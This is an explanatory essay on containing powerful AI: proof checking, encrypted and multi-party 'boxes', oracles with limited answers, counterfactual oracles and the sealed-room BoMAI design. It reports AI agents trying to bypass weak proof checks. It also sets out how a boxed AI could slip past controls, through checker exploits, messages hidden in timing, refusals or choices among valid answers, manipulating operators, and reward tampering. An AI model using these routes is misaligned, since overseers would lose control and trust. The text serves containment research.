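Labour used to be the main obstacle to proofs like seL4's, and AI is removing it. An early attempt using GPT-4 proved about 27% of a few hundred theorems from the seL4 project. A later system proved up to 78% of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark. AI agents have also written cryptographic and networking software together with its proofs, and people spent roughly a twentieth to a fortieth of the usual effort supervising them. The tool that checked the proofs missed some defects, which people caught by testing the software and reading its specifications. The agents also tried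 to bypass the checks where they were weak.

Weak builders can accept a proof from a more capable AI because a checker only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. This simple test works even if the proof is a million lines long and uses ideas that no human has had. The seL4 proofs use a program called Isabelle/HOL, whose designers kept the part that people have to trust as small as possible. A separate small program can check the result again.

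Builders also have to trust the checker. An AI could try to write a proof that exploits a bug in it, or a file that takes over the computer when the checker reads it. Builders can reduce these risks by using several independent checkers on isolated machines, each of which reports only "accepted" or "rejected". They also have to make sure that the proof adds no axioms, since anything can be proved from a false one.

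The builders still have to decide whether the AI proved the right thing. For seL4, writing the main specification took four person-months, while proving that the code met it took more than 20 person-years. An AI could do the proof, which is nearly all of that work, but mistakes in the specification would be the most dangerous. For example, if the specification allows the random-number generator to return any integer, human programmers would be unlikely to make it return a secret, but an AI trying to send a message would look for that kind of freedom.

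Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The equation for noninterference fits on one line, but it depends on a full description of the machine's states, steps and outputs. Even for Alhindi's accounts department, the automatic report of who holds which capability runs to 60,207 lines. Nobody will read it all carefully, so people will read the short policy file it came from and, unless someone has verified the software in between, take that software on trust.

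Some projects already divide the work this way. In an abstract for the 2026 summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes AI agents that write models, code and proofs for seL4 systems, while people validate the properties and audit the results at set points.

Builders can also test a statement by planting a leak. They might take a design that is supposed to be secure, let the AI's program hold a lock on something the observer uses, and ask for a new proof. If the checker still accepts a proof, the statement is wrong because it doesn't rule out the planted leak.

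## Running the AI under encryption

Encryption might deal with every side channel that proofs about software leave open. If the builders encrypted the AI before switching it on and ran it without ever decrypting it, the hardware would handle only data that looks random. Whatever the hardware gave off would reveal nothing about the AI's thoughts.

### Computing on data that the computer cannot read

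A computer normally has to decrypt data before it can process it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer run a program on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result that only someone with the secret key can read. The cryptographer Craig Gentry designed the first such scheme in 2009.

Gentry and three colleagues published a simpler scheme the next year, and a stripped-down version of it works with small numbers. The secret key is an odd number, such as 101. To encrypt a bit, we add it to a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number, which cryptographers call noise.

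- One encryption of 1 is 7 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 712.
- Another is 5 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 512.

We decrypt each number by dividing it by 101 and looking at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0. Here the remainders are 5 and 7, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

Someone without the key can still calculate with these bits. The sum of the two numbers is 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12 and so decrypts to 0, the right last digit for 1 + 1 in binary. Their product is 364,544, which leaves 35 and decrypts to 1, the right answer for 1 × 1. These two operations are enough to run any program, because any program can be broken down into additions and multiplications of single bits.

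The noise, however, grows with each multiplication. If we multiply the product by 712 again, the remainder ought to be 35 × 5 = 175. But a remainder must be smaller than the key, so we get 175 − 101 = 74. Because 74 is even, it decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

Gentry's solution was to refresh the data before this happens. Decryption is itself a program, so the computer can run it under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with a small, fixed amount of noise. The computer can repeat this as often as needed without learning the bit or the key.

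An attacker could guess a key like 101, so real schemes rely on harder problems. According to the security company Zellic, most current FHE schemes use learning with errors (LWE). The attacker gets many equations in the same unknowns, each with an answer that is wrong by a small random amount, and has to find the unknowns. School algebra would be enough if the answers were exact, but nobody knows a fast method that works with the errors and hundreds of unknowns. The claim that none exists is a computational assumption, an unproved belief that a problem is too hard to solve in practice.

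### Christiano's box

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using FHE to contain a superintelligence. He imagined builders who have an AI called Hal that they don't trust, and who want it to design a friendly AI for them. His plan goes like this:

1. The builders encrypt Hal, and all the data it might need, with a public key, which can encrypt messages but not decrypt them. They keep the secret key isolated from the computer.
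2. The computer runs Hal under encryption for a few hours, and Hal writes an encrypted message.
3. The builders destroy Hal and keep the message.
4. The computer runs an arbiter, also under encryption. This is a program that checks whether the message contains the code of a certifiably friendly AI. Its verdict is a single encrypted bit.
5. The builders decrypt only that bit. If the verdict is no, they stop.
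6. If it is yes, the computer runs the new AI, still under encryption, and the builders decrypt only what the new AI outputs.

Nobody ever reads anything that Hal wrote. The builders read the words of another AI, and only after the arbiter has certified it.

The builders could also use the same box for less ambitious tasks, such as solving a problem that has exactly one solution, with an arbiter that passes only the correct answer. Hal could refuse to answer, but it would have no other influence on what they read. If the problem had several solutions, Hal could choose which one they read.

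### Why the AI cannot affect the room

The argument that the box works is what cryptographers call a reduction. It shows that if Hal could escape in a certain way, someone could use the escape to break the encryption.

Suppose that Hal's thinking did affect the room. There would then be some detector, perhaps a thermometer or an antenna, that could tell whether the computer was running Hal or a harmless program of the same length. Anyone could use it to break the encryption:

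1. Take an encrypted program that is either Hal or the harmless one.
2. Run it, which requires only the public key.
3. Read the detector to find out which program it was.

If the computational assumption is true, no such detector exists, because the assumption implies that nobody can feasibly tell two encryptions apart without the secret key. In Christiano's words, running the AI has "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world".

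This is similar to noninterference but covers much more. Rushby's equation applies only to the outputs engineers included in their model of the machine, while the reduction applies to every fan and wire, including those the builders forgot, as long as they never touch the key or the unencrypted data. It is weaker in that it allows effects that would take an infeasible amount of computing to detect. Because a detector could exploit any physical process, the assumption strictly has to hold against quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

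The computer also has to run the same steps whatever the data is. One reader of the post worried that an AI could send a message through its pattern of branches, the points where a program does one thing or another depending on a result. To prevent this, the computer has to work out both branches and select the right result under encryption. It also has to touch every memory location each time, so as not to reveal which one the program is using. With 500 megabytes of memory, that is half a billion operations for each read or write. Neural networks suit this method much better, because most of them do their calculations in a fixed order whatever the input.

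### The key and the arbiter

The reduction doesn't cover what happens once somebody uses the secret key. The computer that decrypts the verdict gives off radiation too, and Christiano worried that a sufficiently powerful AI could recover the key from that radiation. He suggested decrypting on a quantum computer or destroying the key, though destroying it would require a new cryptographic method to reveal the final message.

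A simpler risk, raised by a commenter, is that curious builders might decrypt a rejected message just to see what it said. The commenter wanted encryption that would open only if the message passed the test. Cryptographers have since designed schemes close to this, in which a key reveals the result of one chosen calculation and nothing else, but these schemes are even less practical than FHE.

Christiano considered the arbiter the weakest part of the plan. An arbiter that wrongly accepts one program in a trillion would be excellent at screening programs picked at random, but a superintelligence would search for one that gets through.

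His answer was to use only arbiters simple enough to verify. For example, the builders could give the AI some physical data and ask for a short program that predicts it. The arbiter would check the program's length and its predictions, and report only whether the AI had found a very simple explanation. The AI would interact with the arbiter only by handing over a string of bits of an agreed length, and engineers already know how to prove things about programs that run under such conditions.

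Another commenter proposed using several arbiters. If each has a flaw that the AI can exploit with probability 1/2, and the flaws are independent, the AI can fool two arbiters with probability 1/4 and ten with probability 1/1,024. The objection in the thread was that nobody could be confident that the flaws are independent. This is right, because programmers who work separately often make the same mistakes. Extra arbiters are worth having, but the builders shouldn't estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities.

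### Certifying a mind that an enemy built

Yudkowsky objected in a comment on Christiano's post that the plan is useful only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and certify a friendly AI that it designs, but can't build a friendly AI themselves. He thought this combination very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind would start with a fairly stupid AI built by people with good intentions, and show that it kept its goals each time it modified itself. Such proofs rely on good intentions being there from the start, so checking a finished mind from a hostile source would take much stronger methods.

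Christiano replied that he also thought people were very unlikely to build a friendly AI directly before they could build a hostile one. He added that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. The builders would need only a formal language that can express what "friendly" means and in which a superintelligence could find a proof. He admitted that this might be as hard as the original problem.

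A third commenter sided with Yudkowsky, arguing by analogy that nobody built space suits for horses because by the time people could get to the Moon, they also had electric rovers. Someone replied that nobody had to take special care to invent rovers first, whereas Yudkowsky's whole career was based on the fear that people will build a dangerous AI long before they know how to build a friendly one.

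Yudkowsky's objection is convincing against the original plan, because nobody has a formal definition of friendliness that they would trust with the world. It is weak against narrower uses. If the builders want a mathematical proof or a circuit that meets a precise specification, the arbiter is a proof checker, which already exists. Christiano later added to the post that friendliness wasn't really central to it, and that he was describing a general way to quarantine dangerous code.

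### How slow it is

Critics of encrypted boxes argue that FHE is far too slow for a powerful AI. They estimate that it makes a computer 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower.

| Slowdown | Time needed for one minute of ordinary thinking | For one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 2,700 years |

The range is plausible, but the main example doesn't fit it. Multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers reportedly takes about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds for unencrypted ones, a slowdown of billions. The mismatch is probably because some schemes pack thousands of numbers into a single encryption and process them together, so the time per number is much shorter than the wait for one result suggests. Neural networks benefit from this because they do the same operation on many numbers at once. The estimates have also improved a lot since around 2010, when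 an optimistic guess was a slowdown of a couple of billion, even with dedicated hardware.

With Gentry's refreshing step, the computation needed to run a program under FHE grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. The critics also use a formula that leaves this step out, so the computation doubles with each additional operation that has to wait for the one before. That would make long programs impossible to run under FHE, which is the problem the refreshing step was designed to avoid.

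Special chips would help. Even the critics accept that, with several breakthroughs, the slowdown might fall to a factor of 10 to 100. They think this would still be too much, because training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and no company under competitive pressure would choose to pay ten times as much.

That figure assumes that the builders train the AI under encryption. Training it normally and encrypting only the finished AI would take far less computation, but the AI would become dangerous before it was in the box, which is also a weakness of Leong's plan for slow hardware. As a compromise, the builders could train the AI normally until they no longer trust it and encrypt the rest of the training, if they can tell when that point comes.

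The critics are probably right that no company will run its main products under encryption. The slowdown matters less for a few important questions. If encryption made the AI 1,000 times slower, a problem that normally takes it a minute would take about 17 hours. The slowdown would also reduce the AI's speed advantage over its builders.

### What the discoveries of 2026 mean for the assumption

The builders are relying on a problem being too hard for an AI that is better at mathematics than they are. In 2026, AI systems showed how risky this can be.

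The most famous hypothesis to fail was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of answers satisfies a list of conditions, each about at most three yes-or-no variables. With *n* variables, there are 2^*n* sets of answers to try. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis held that the time must still grow exponentially, so that each additional variable multiplies it by at least some fixed factor greater than 1.

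The refutation does not show that 3-SAT is easy, and it leaves open whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P equaled NP, all the computational assumptions behind FHE would be false. Encryption only requires that breaking it take too long in practice, which is possible even if the running time grows more slowly than an exponential.

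The cryptographer Nigel Smart had ChatGPT work out what the refutation would mean for LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes an attack on some versions of the problem. For a puzzle of size *N*, the exponent in the attack's running time is roughly *N* divided by the square root of log *N*. To double that divisor, *N* has to grow from a thousand to a trillion, so the attack would overtake existing ones only at astronomical sizes.

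LWE has an unstructured version, whose equations have random coefficients, and structured versions, whose coefficients follow an algebraic pattern that makes encryption much faster. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a slightly faster attack on the unstructured version for certain combinations of error size and number range.

On 30 November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by its AI, that is a much bigger improvement against structured versions. Its running time is *n* raised to a power proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured block, called its degree, and the number of blocks stays fixed. The table compares these kinds of growth, leaving out all constants.

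| Size *n* | Exponential, 2^*n* | Hu's rate, 2^(*n* / ln ln *n*) | Anthropic's rate, *n*^(log₂ *n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^529 | 2^100 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | about 2^27,000 | 2^256 |

Leaving out the constants makes the new attack look far more dangerous than it is today. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes the number of operations needed to attack the current encryption standards as "galactic". Attacking even the smallest of them would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of the standards to do nothing for now.

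In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) was more worried about the theory. He wrote that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", and that constants often improve. He had long asked why the standards bodies would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting the larger keys that unstructured problems need. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a later update in which Aaronson added that the computation the attack needs also grows exponentially with the number of blocks, so its effect on real encryption may depend on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

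Encrypted boxes may be more exposed to the new attack than the standards are. CIRG notes that the standards keep each block's degree at 256 and add blocks for more security. Many of the fastest FHE schemes instead use a single block with a degree in the tens of thousands, and the new attack improves most in that direction. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run the attack, but builders who want a box to last would be wise to use unstructured LWE, even though the machine will be slower. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure.

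This is still only evidence, not proof. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say these weaknesses are unrelated to the results on structured problems and do not affect the new standards, but are not publishing their methods. A more capable AI might find more weaknesses.

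Encryption can also fail when the assumption it rests on is true. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) set AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic designs. Eight of the designs failed, each because of a mistake in what its designers had built on top of the assumption. For example, one voting system was supposed to keep votes secret, but someone coercing a voter could find out how they had voted. Builders designing a new kind of encrypted box should probably worry more about such mistakes than about LWE.

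Breaking the encryption would not automatically free the AI. The reduction shows that an AI that affects the room has broken the encryption, but the reverse doesn't follow. Even with a method for reading the encrypted data, the AI couldn't take control of the computer to apply it, because the computer only follows its fixed list of operations. The greater danger is that somebody outside copies the encrypted AI, waits until a better attack or a quantum computer is available, and then decrypts it. The builders should therefore destroy every encrypted copy when they have finished, as they do with Hal.

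### Splitting the AI between three computers

A box with perfect secrecy would not need a computational assumption. In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, Terrisse (2023) planned to build one on a quantum computer, using an encryption scheme that would make programs at most three times slower. Terrisse forecast that even if thousands of cryptographers agreed the finished box was sound, a superintelligence would still have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw.

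Terrisse found a flaw much sooner. The computer running the program could work out some of the hidden data. Certain operations change one bit only if another bit is 1, so if the encrypted data stayed the same after such an operation, the other bit was 0. The scheme came from *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security* (Liang, 2013), whose abstract already mentions that the computing step depends on the secret key. Encryption can't protect against a computer that needs the key to run the AI. Researchers have also proved that any fully homomorphic quantum scheme with secrecy this strong has an exponential overhead, so a better design would not have made the plan practical.

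*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, July 2026) proposed dividing the AI between several computers instead. This uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the data. In the 1980s, two groups of cryptographers invented versions whose security doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute.

For example, suppose the AI's data includes the numbers 2 and 3, and all numbers wrap around at 11, so 12 becomes 1 and −5 becomes 6. To hide the 2, the builders draw a line that starts at 2 and has a random slope, here 5. They give the first computer, Alice, the line's height after one step, which is 2 + 5 = 7. The second computer, Bob, gets the height after two steps, which is 12 and wraps around to 1. The third, Charlie, gets the height after three steps, which is 17 and wraps around to 6. The builders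 hide the 3 the same way, using a line that starts at 3 and has a random slope of 7.

Alice can't learn anything about the secret from her 7. For each starting number from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives a line through her point, and the builders chose the slope at random. A one-time pad provides the same kind of secrecy. But two points determine a line, so any two of the computers could find the secret by combining their numbers.

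To add the secrets, each computer adds its own two numbers. The sums lie on a new line that starts at 5, which is 2 + 3. To multiply, each computer multiplies its two numbers. The products lie on a curve that starts at 6, as they should, but it takes three points to determine this curve and would take even more after another multiplication. The computers therefore have to turn the curve back into a line:

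1. They jointly generate a random number that none of them knows, in this case 9, and share it out both as a curve and as a line.
2. They add the curve for 9 to the curve for the product, and reveal where the total starts. This is 6 + 9 = 15, or 4. It gives nothing away, because the 9 was random.
3. Each computer subtracts its point on the line for 9 from 4. The results lie on a line that starts at 4 − 9 = −5, or 6.

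| | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Second secret | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Product, on a curve | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Random number, on a line | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Product, on a line | 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

The computers can now add and multiply as many times as needed, which is enough to run any program. When they finish, they send their shares of the result to the builders, who combine them.

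The reduction becomes simpler as well as stronger. Terrisse argues that if the AI made Alice's computer blow up, the explosion would reveal something about the AI. But Alice's computer handles only random numbers, which are equally likely whatever the AI is doing, so the AI can't make it blow up. The discoveries of 2026 don't affect this argument, and a proof that P equals NP wouldn't either.

Multi-party computation is also much faster than FHE. Terrisse tested it on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules and can in principle run any program. Each step of a large pattern took about a second, only three times as long as without the protection. However, the shares for all three computers were on one machine, so the test didn't include the time it would take to send them over a network.

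Real computers would have to be far apart, because the secrecy disappears if the shares from any two end up in the same place. Terrisse cites covert channels that work over 87.5 metres, and recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, each in a metal enclosure, with a single secure wire between each pair. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so if an AI needed 10,000 rounds of messages to produce a word, the distance would add only about 33 milliseconds per word. The volume of messages would probably be a bigger problem, since a large model does an enormous number of multiplications.

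With this design, the builders can tolerate a leak from one computer, a great improvement on a box where any leak may be fatal. The AI can't signal through Alice's fan or Bob's power cable alone, because each depends only on random numbers. It could signal through anything that picked up both, such as a shared power supply. Using more computers makes this harder, and the design needs more than two anyway, because two can add this way but can't multiply. With five, an eavesdropper would need the shares from three, and in general the secret is safe as long as fewer than half of the computers leak.

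The basic version also assumes that every computer follows the instructions. Stronger versions still work if a minority don't, but they are more complicated, and so is the proof that they work.

### Who holds the keys

The critics who object to FHE's computational overhead also worry about what would happen if an encrypted box worked. Whoever held the secret key and ran the tests would decide whether and when to release a superintelligence. The critics think this concentration of power might be as dangerous as an AI with bad goals, even if the people in charge meant well.

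Secret sharing can spread this power too. The builders could divide the key among, say, seven countries, so that decrypting a result would take any five of them. Sharing only the key adds very little computation. The critics add that running the whole computation jointly would make FHE another hundred times slower. That is true if the parties combine the two methods, but the box made of three computers doesn't use FHE.

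The number of keyholders needed is a compromise. If five have to agree, a thief or a persuasive AI has to win over five, but three who refuse or lose their shares can block everyone else. In the box with three computers, any two operators could also rebuild the AI from their shares and run it wherever they liked. The builders would have to choose operators who are unlikely to cooperate, such as rival governments.

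Encryption protects secrets for bad builders as well as good ones. Terrisse considered giving up the project because it might help people train a dangerous AI on rented computers without the owners noticing. Encryption also prevents well-meaning builders from reading the AI's thoughts while it runs, so they wouldn't see it plotting or, if it were conscious, suffering.

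## The danger in the answers an AI is allowed to give

Chalmers argued in 2010 that a perfectly leakproof box is impossible, or at least pointless. Even watching an AI lets some information out, and an AI has to affect people somehow to be of any use to them.

The dilemma that a box is either impossible or pointless applies only to boxes that let out nothing at all. Even for those, "impossible" is too strong, because builders could split an AI between distant computers with no output, which would keep the physical leaks very small, and destroy it without ever looking at what it did. Such a box is nearly pointless because it gives no answers, although it would still be better than no box if somebody was going to run the AI anyway. Mathematicians could use a box that lets out one bit to learn whether a conjecture is true, and it is hard to see how one bit could do much harm. So the builders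 need to know how much harm an AI can do with a limited answer.

### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined several ways of controlling one and found that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges".

The main challenge remains even if the box is perfect, because the AI's answers affect the world. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one available answer that would eventually lead to its release. If nothing else constrains the oracle, it gives that answer.

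An oracle can also do harm just by trying to be right. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle rewarded for answers that come true may phrase an answer to make it come true. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank. People who ask about future risks usually want a warning that lets them prevent the disaster, which would make the prediction false. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy would have a reason not to give that warning.

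Builders can respond by limiting which answers the oracle can give, or by changing what it gains from them.

### A limit on what short answers can do

There is a simple limit on the harm a short answer can do, however intelligent the AI is. An answer of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Let *p*(*m*) be the probability that the answer *m* leads to disaster once the builders have received it. If they picked an answer at random, the probability of disaster would be the average of all these probabilities, which we can call ε:

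ε = (sum of *p*(*m*) over all answers) ÷ 2ⁿ

The sum is therefore 2ⁿ × ε. No probability is negative, so no single answer can have a probability larger than the whole sum:

worst *p*(*m*) ≤ 2ⁿ × ε

Suppose some chemists have a list of 2²⁰ compounds, about a million, and ask an AI which one to test as a drug, so the answer is 20 bits long. The chemists estimate that testing a compound picked at random would cause a disaster with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the AI picks the worst compound on the list, the probability of disaster is at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

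The limit quickly gets weaker as answers get longer. This table keeps ε at 2⁻⁴⁰:

| Length of answer | Highest possible risk from the worst answer |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 in 550 billion |
| 20 bits | 1 in a million |
| 30 bits | 1 in a thousand |
| 40 bits | 1, so no limit at all |

Forty bits is only five characters of text. ε is usually much smaller for long answers, because nearly all random strings of letters are gibberish, but this doesn't help. A page of 2,000 characters contains 16,000 bits. If one of the 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible pages were certain to cause a disaster, ε would be at least 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, and the limit would be at least 1. To get any reassurance from the formula, the builders would already have to know that no such page exists, which is what they wanted to find out.

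The formula is equally useless if the builders don't know ε. They can't measure a risk of one in a trillion by experiment, since trying a trillion random answers at one a second would take more than 30,000 years. The chemists can at least argue from what they know about similar compounds. But ε has to be the risk from random answers that people believe came from the AI, because a chemist who takes ordinary precautions with a compound picked at random might skip them for one recommended by a superintelligence.

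The builders also have to count everything the AI controls. If it can choose among 1,024 moments to reply, its timing can carry another ten bits, and the chemists' limit rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The builders can remove those bits by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

### Safe answers that are dangerous together

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "low-bandwidth oracle" for an oracle that can choose only from a short list of permitted answers. They warn against using several of these oracles to get around the limit. Suppose the builders trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would be one of 32 messages they consider safe, but they wouldn't know whether all 1,024 combinations are safe. If the first half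 can't be checked without the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about its future rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want it to care only about its next answer. They also say builders should split a question only if they can check each part, reward the oracle and shut it down before asking for the next.

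The builders should also avoid questions where the oracle can make an answer true by giving it. If it predicts which share will rise most this week, investors may buy that share and make the prediction come true. By contrast, naming the compound most likely to kill a bacterium doesn't change how well the compound works.

Some useful questions, such as which of a hundred research projects to fund, have no obvious right answer even afterwards. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with a random project from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. This is a clever way to get a judgement with an answer of only seven bits. But a funded project could have large effects, so the builders would need to be confident that every project on the list is safe, including any that would be especially useful to a boxed AI.

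### Answers that leave the AI no choice

The formula depends on how many answers the AI can choose between, and a long answer doesn't always give it much choice. Christiano's encrypted box used this idea for problems with exactly one solution.

If a checker accepts *k* different answers, the AI has *k* + 1 options, because it can also refuse to answer. For example, the builders might ask for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, with the smaller one first. The correct answer is about 2,000 bits long, but there is only one, so the AI can choose only whether to give it, which is one bit of freedom.

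Checking that an AI's answer is valid doesn't stop the AI from hiding a message in it if the problem has many solutions. Suppose the AI draws up a school timetable in which 30 pairs of lessons could swap places without breaking any rule. There are then 2³⁰ valid timetables, more than a billion, and the AI can hide a 30-bit message in its choice between them. The builders could have a simple program toss a coin for each pair and swap the lessons if it lands heads. This would scramble the message without making the timetable any worse. However, the program can only scramble choices that the builders have noticed.

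Refusals can also add up to a message. If the builders ask a thousand questions, each with one correct answer, the AI can send up to 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, by choosing which to answer. If they ask the questions in a fixed order and stop permanently at the first refusal, there are only 1,001 possible outcomes, which limits the message to about ten bits. But then one question the AI really can't answer ends the whole session.

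A correct answer can still be harmful. The factors of a large number might be somebody's encryption key, and the only molecule that meets a specification might be a poison. But in these cases the people who wrote the question determined the answer, even if they didn't know what it would be. The builders then have to judge whether the question is safe, and they can do this before they switch the AI on.

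### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a counterfactual oracle, which can give long answers because it gets no reward when anyone reads them. It works like this:

1. The builders ask the oracle to predict something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle answers, and a random device decides whether to hide the answer. This hiding is called an erasure.
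3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. People read the answer only after that.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.

The oracle doesn't know whether its answer will be erased before anyone reads it. It earns a reward only if the answer is erased, and an unread answer can't manipulate anyone. So the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

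The reward has to make honesty the best policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score for stating the true average. A simple example is minus the square of the error. If a price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an oracle that answers 15 scores −25 either way. An oracle that answers 10 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −50.

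A test of the idea used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw a prediction, it had no effect on the profit. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, a prediction of 6 that people saw led to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

As intended, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would settle on 10.5 for the same company, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, but only because publishing it had raised the profit by three quarters. This is harmless in a toy example, but an oracle predicting wars or elections would have the same incentive to make its predictions come true.

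The design has several practical limits:

- The automatic system has to be able to score the answer without anyone's help. If the question is whether a treatment works, the builders have to test the treatment whenever there is an erasure.
- The builders can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might expect them to, and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.
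- The oracle learns only from erasures. If the builders hide one answer in a hundred, it takes about 100,000 questions to give the oracle a thousand lessons.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that needs no real erasures, because they happen only in the imaginary world the AI uses to plan its answers.

A more basic problem is that all this works only if the oracle is trying to maximise the reward the builders designed, whereas boxing is meant to work whatever the AI's goals are. An AI that had picked up some other goal during training might accept a reward of zero in exchange for a chance to influence its readers.

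### The sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) combine a similar incentive with a physical box in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their design is called BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It is myopic, or short-sighted, because it is designed to maximize only its reward in the current session, or episode.

The AI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator decides to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets no reward for the remaining time. By the time anything the AI has said can affect the outside world, its rewards for the episode are fixed, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world.

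The operator's room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between each layer and a Faraday cage around the outside. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air gets into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues say that this job would be much safer than coal mining. They also consider whether the operator could send a signal by moving around and blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

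Cohen and colleagues found a gap in their own argument. BoMAI has to learn from experience how its rewards work, and it might conclude either that its reward is the number the operator types or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories make the same predictions, so more experience can't show the AI which is right. If it believed its reward was the stored number, it might persuade the operator to have someone change that number after the episode.

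The solution is to make BoMAI prefer theories that need little memory to compute what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's starting probability by a number β less than 1. If β is 1/10, a theory that needs six more units starts out a million times less likely. The theory about the stored number has to model the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

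From this, Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only "benign" theories approaches 1 as β approaches zero. A theory is benign if, according to it, BoMAI's rewards don't depend on anything BoMAI causes outside the room. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses some of its early actions.

The proof depends on these assumptions:

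- The truth about the world and about the mentor is among the theories BoMAI considers. This makes BoMAI impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over.
- Every sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the truth does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The assumption about memory is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at neural networks that did well in ten simple simulated environments and found that larger environments generally needed larger networks. The pattern is rough, though, because two versions of a walking task had equally large environments by their measure, but one needed a network four times as wide as the other.

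The word "eventually" is also a problem, because the theorem doesn't limit how many episodes this takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe earlier, because it would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This argument is reasonable for an AI that starts with no knowledge, but a language model would already know a great deal about the outside world when it entered the room.

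### Whether a contented prisoner needs walls

Cohen had posted an earlier version of the design online as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and offered prizes for good criticism. One commenter argued that either the AI doesn't want to get out, so the box doesn't need to be secure, or it can't get out, so the AI doesn't need to be safe. BoMAI seemed to be the first kind, at least if manipulating the operator was easier than breaking out, so the room would be unnecessary.

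Cohen replied that BoMAI is truly boxed, unlike an AI that prints its answers on a screen in the outside world. According to the paper, BoMAI has no reason to affect the outside world only because the room is sealed. If it could message an accomplice who would raise its reward before the episode ended, it would have a reason to do so.

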